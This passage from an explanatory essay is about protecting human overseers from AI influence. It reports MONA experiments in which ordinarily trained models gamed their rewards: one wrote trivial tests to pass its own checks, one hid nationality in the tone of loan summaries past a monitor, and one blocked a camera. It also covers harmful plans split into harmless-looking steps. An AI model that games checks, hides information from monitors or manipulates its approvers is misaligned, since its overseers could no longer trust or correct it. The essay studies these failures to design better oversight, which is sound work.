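while MONA maximises only

rᵢ + aᵢ.

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward, and aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing the results. The AI can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The evaluation checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It scored high on the evaluation but low on a separate set of good tests. A model trained with MONA, which received the same feedback on each step, scored lower on the evaluation but wrote better programs.

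In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The ordinarily trained model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't notice. The decisions of the model trained with MONA did not depend on nationality.

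The third experiment was a simple game in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026) calculated the rates in the first two rows below from the original project's published data. In the same paper, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath added a version in which a trained model gives the approval.

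| Training method | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with exact approval | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with approval from a trained model | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at its task has few chances to cheat. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and thinks too little training explains the failures. The result leaves open whether approval from an imperfect judge can be both safe and useful.

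The overseer must not base approval on what happened after the step. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each decision and used the result as the approval. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through tone. This finding conflicts with a proposal by other researchers to reduce flattery by showing raters the simulated results of an AI's advice. Seeing the results may help raters notice that pleasant advice was bad, but it also rewards an AI for any trick that makes the results look good.

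MONA mainly addresses influence that builds up over time. If a planning AI is rewarded when the committee finally votes yes, ordinary training can teach it to use the first session to change the councillors' standards. MONA would base the reward for that session only on what the overseer thought of it at the time. The AI could still earn more reward within a session by persuading the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues say that the AI therefore keeps an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, and that the method can't prevent flattery in single answers.

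MONA also rules out good ideas that no overseer can recognise in advance. The researchers' example is the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025 because they considered the risks of those systems too low to justify the loss in performance.

### When every step looks harmless

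MONA changes what an AI learns to do, but it can't protect a judge from an AI that already has a harmful plan and divides it into steps that each look harmless. A judge who approves each step separately may miss the danger, as with the agent that opens a customer file and then sends an email.

Checking every combination of actions quickly becomes impossible. An agent that takes 1,000 actions produces 499,500 pairs to check, and some harmful plans involve more than two actions. Software can help, for example by recording which data the agent has read and then blocking it from sending emails, but only against dangers that someone has already thought of.

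The same thing can happen to a city over several years. The committee might approve test drilling, then the purchase of some land, then an early order for the boring machine because the manufacturer has a long waiting list. Each decision is defensible alone. But when the tunnel itself comes up for a vote, the city has already spent €80 million, and councillors who would have rejected it at the start may feel it's too late to stop.

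Voting on the whole plan at the start would show how these decisions are connected, but the councillors would have to judge hundreds of pages at once. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that people can still evaluate accurately. For a big project, it's probably better to approve the overall plan first, then check each step against it and count everything spent so far. This still depends on the proposer being honest in the overall plan.

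### Protecting the judge

A committee can make itself harder to influence, without changing the AI, by writing down its criteria before it sees any proposal, including which failures would rule a plan out. This is the most direct protection against an argument that slowly changes its members' standards. If the AI's minutes misstated the committee's priorities, the written criteria would also help members correct the record, provided they kept their own copy.

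A committee sometimes has good reasons to change its approval criteria, and a complete ban on changes would stop it from learning. It could allow changes by a separate vote, held before anyone works out which plan would benefit. Publishing the criteria also lets the AI tailor its plan to them, so the committee could hold back some tests and choose among them at random after the AI has submitted its plan. Even if the AI searched through ten thousand plans, it couldn't have selected one for passing a particular test that nobody had chosen yet, although it may have selected one for passing tests of that kind.

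Some evidence supports asking judges to form their own view before seeing an algorithm's advice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) discusses this as a way to make people less dependent on the advice. But in both the COVID-19 study and the experiment with sad and happy faces, people gave their own answers first, and the AI still influenced them.

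Gathering evidence without the proposer's help matters more when the judge can't tell good work from bad by reading it. For example, Gemini wrote trivial tests for its own program, so passing them meant little, and only the researchers' separate tests revealed the problem. The city should hire its own geologist and decide where the boreholes go, which costs money and may take months. A second AI that argues against the plan can also help, as it did in several of the debate experiments, but neither measure helps if nobody thinks to examine the ground.

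Limits on the length and speed of the AI's messages make its claims easier to check. If each claim takes ten minutes to verify, a conversation with 37 claims needs more than six hours of work, and one with 12 needs two. In the persuasion trials, such limits made the AI less persuasive, but it still matched the coached debaters. A strict limit may also exclude an important warning, so the committee should choose which topics the AI has to cover.

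Delaying a decision that is hard to reverse gives persuasion time to fade, as it did in the persuasion trials. Waiting works less well if the AI keeps sending arguments, or if the councillors have already announced their support and don't want to back down. The committee should also use the time to look for missing facts, since waiting alone won't supply them. Delaying a good plan may mean another year of traffic jams, and delaying an urgent repair may do too much harm.

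### Five judges and one trick

Several judges help if they make different mistakes. Suppose five councillors vote by majority, and each of them is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058,

or about 6 per cent. The majority is much more reliable than any one of them. But if the same misleading summary fools all five in the same 20 per cent of cases, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the four extra councillors add nothing.

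Most real committees probably fall in between. If a shared trick fools everyone in 10 per cent of cases, and independent mistakes raise each councillor's error rate to 20 per cent, the majority is wrong in about 11 per cent of cases. Even a committee of a hundred would be wrong in at least 10 per cent.

If the five councillors' errors were independent, requiring all five to agree would let through only about 0.03 per cent of bad plans. It would also let through only 33 per cent of good plans, since each councillor wrongly rejects a fifth of them. Requiring unanimity would be no better than a majority vote at stopping a trick that fools all five.

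Making judges differ is therefore usually more useful than adding more of them. They could write down their votes before they discuss the plan and get their information from different people. Each could also have a separate task, but if only one of five councillors reads the ground survey, the other four can outvote her. She needs the right to stop the vote until someone has answered her objection. The AI should address all the judges together, because in private it could tell each of them a different story.

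### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

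These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An AI that only drafts a city's transport plan probably isn't on the list.

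Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. Warnings didn't stop biased writing assistants from shifting people's opinions. A bank employee might know about automation bias and still not notice that an AI describes English applicants more coldly than Welsh ones. Article 14 has a stronger rule for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If both people only look at the same two photographs, though, the same resemblance may mislead them.

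Ben Green, who teaches at the University of Michigan's Ford School, doubts that requiring human oversight works. Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask, and automation bias persists even after training. Second, the policies make it easier to justify using a faulty algorithm, because a person is officially in control. Green calls this a false sense of security, which lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes another reason from an article about Gmail: overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

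His remedy is to examine the arrangement before anyone uses it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports its proposed form of human oversight. The public would then review the agency's justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Weak oversight may still be better than none. In the COVID-19 study, people rejected more of the AI's wrong answers than of its right ones, and one open-source maintainer refused an AI agent's proposal. But weak oversight can also create a false sense of security. If a city buys a less reliable AI because a committee will check its work, and the committee catches only a few mistakes, the city may be worse off than it would be with a better AI and no committee.

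Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight often fails and sometimes isn't humanly possible, but see this as a reason to design it better. The people responsible must understand the system well enough to recognise a problem and have the power to act on it. A compliance officer should also be able to demand changes. They treat human oversight as one layer of protection, since it can't address every risk. Their position is closer to Green's than it first appears, because both would judge a procedure by its results rather than by whether a person signs at the end.

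Green's remedy has a weakness too, because the public review is itself an approval after inspection, and an AI vendor could influence it with selective evidence or a one-sided campaign. But the reviewers would be asking how many planted errors the overseers caught in a test. An independent laboratory can measure that, so it is much easier to check than whether a tunnel will be worth its cost in twenty years.

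### The procedures compared

Researchers have directly tested the effects of limits on length and speed, and of opposing advisers, on people. The other effects in this table are inferences from how the procedure works or from related experiments.

| Procedure | Perception | Conversation | Long argument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of fixed answers | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it if people ask few questions | AI can pick a bad answer; little use for new ideas |
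| Counterfactual oracle | Removes the reward for it | Removes the reward for it | Removes the reward for it | Works only for predictions that a machine can score |
| Machine-checked proof, hidden from the judge | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it | Few important questions are theorems |
| Step-by-step approval with MONA | Little effect | Little effect within a step | Removes the reward for preparing later approvals | Harmless-looking steps can combine |
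| Criteria fixed in advance | Little effect | Some protection | Strong protection if judges keep to them | Proposer can aim at known criteria |
| Independent evidence | Some protection | Protects on facts that judges check | Protects on facts that judges check | Nobody may think of the right check |
| Opposing adviser | Little effect | Often helps | Uncertain for complex arguments | Neither side may be able to find the flaw |
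| Limits on length and speed | Little effect on pictures | Reduces it | Slows it down | May cut out important information |
| Delay before the decision | Probably fades | Often fades by more than half in a month | Little effect if the AI keeps arguing | Delays good plans too |
| Several judges | Helps if their errors differ | Helps if their errors differ | Helps if their errors differ | One trick can fool them all |
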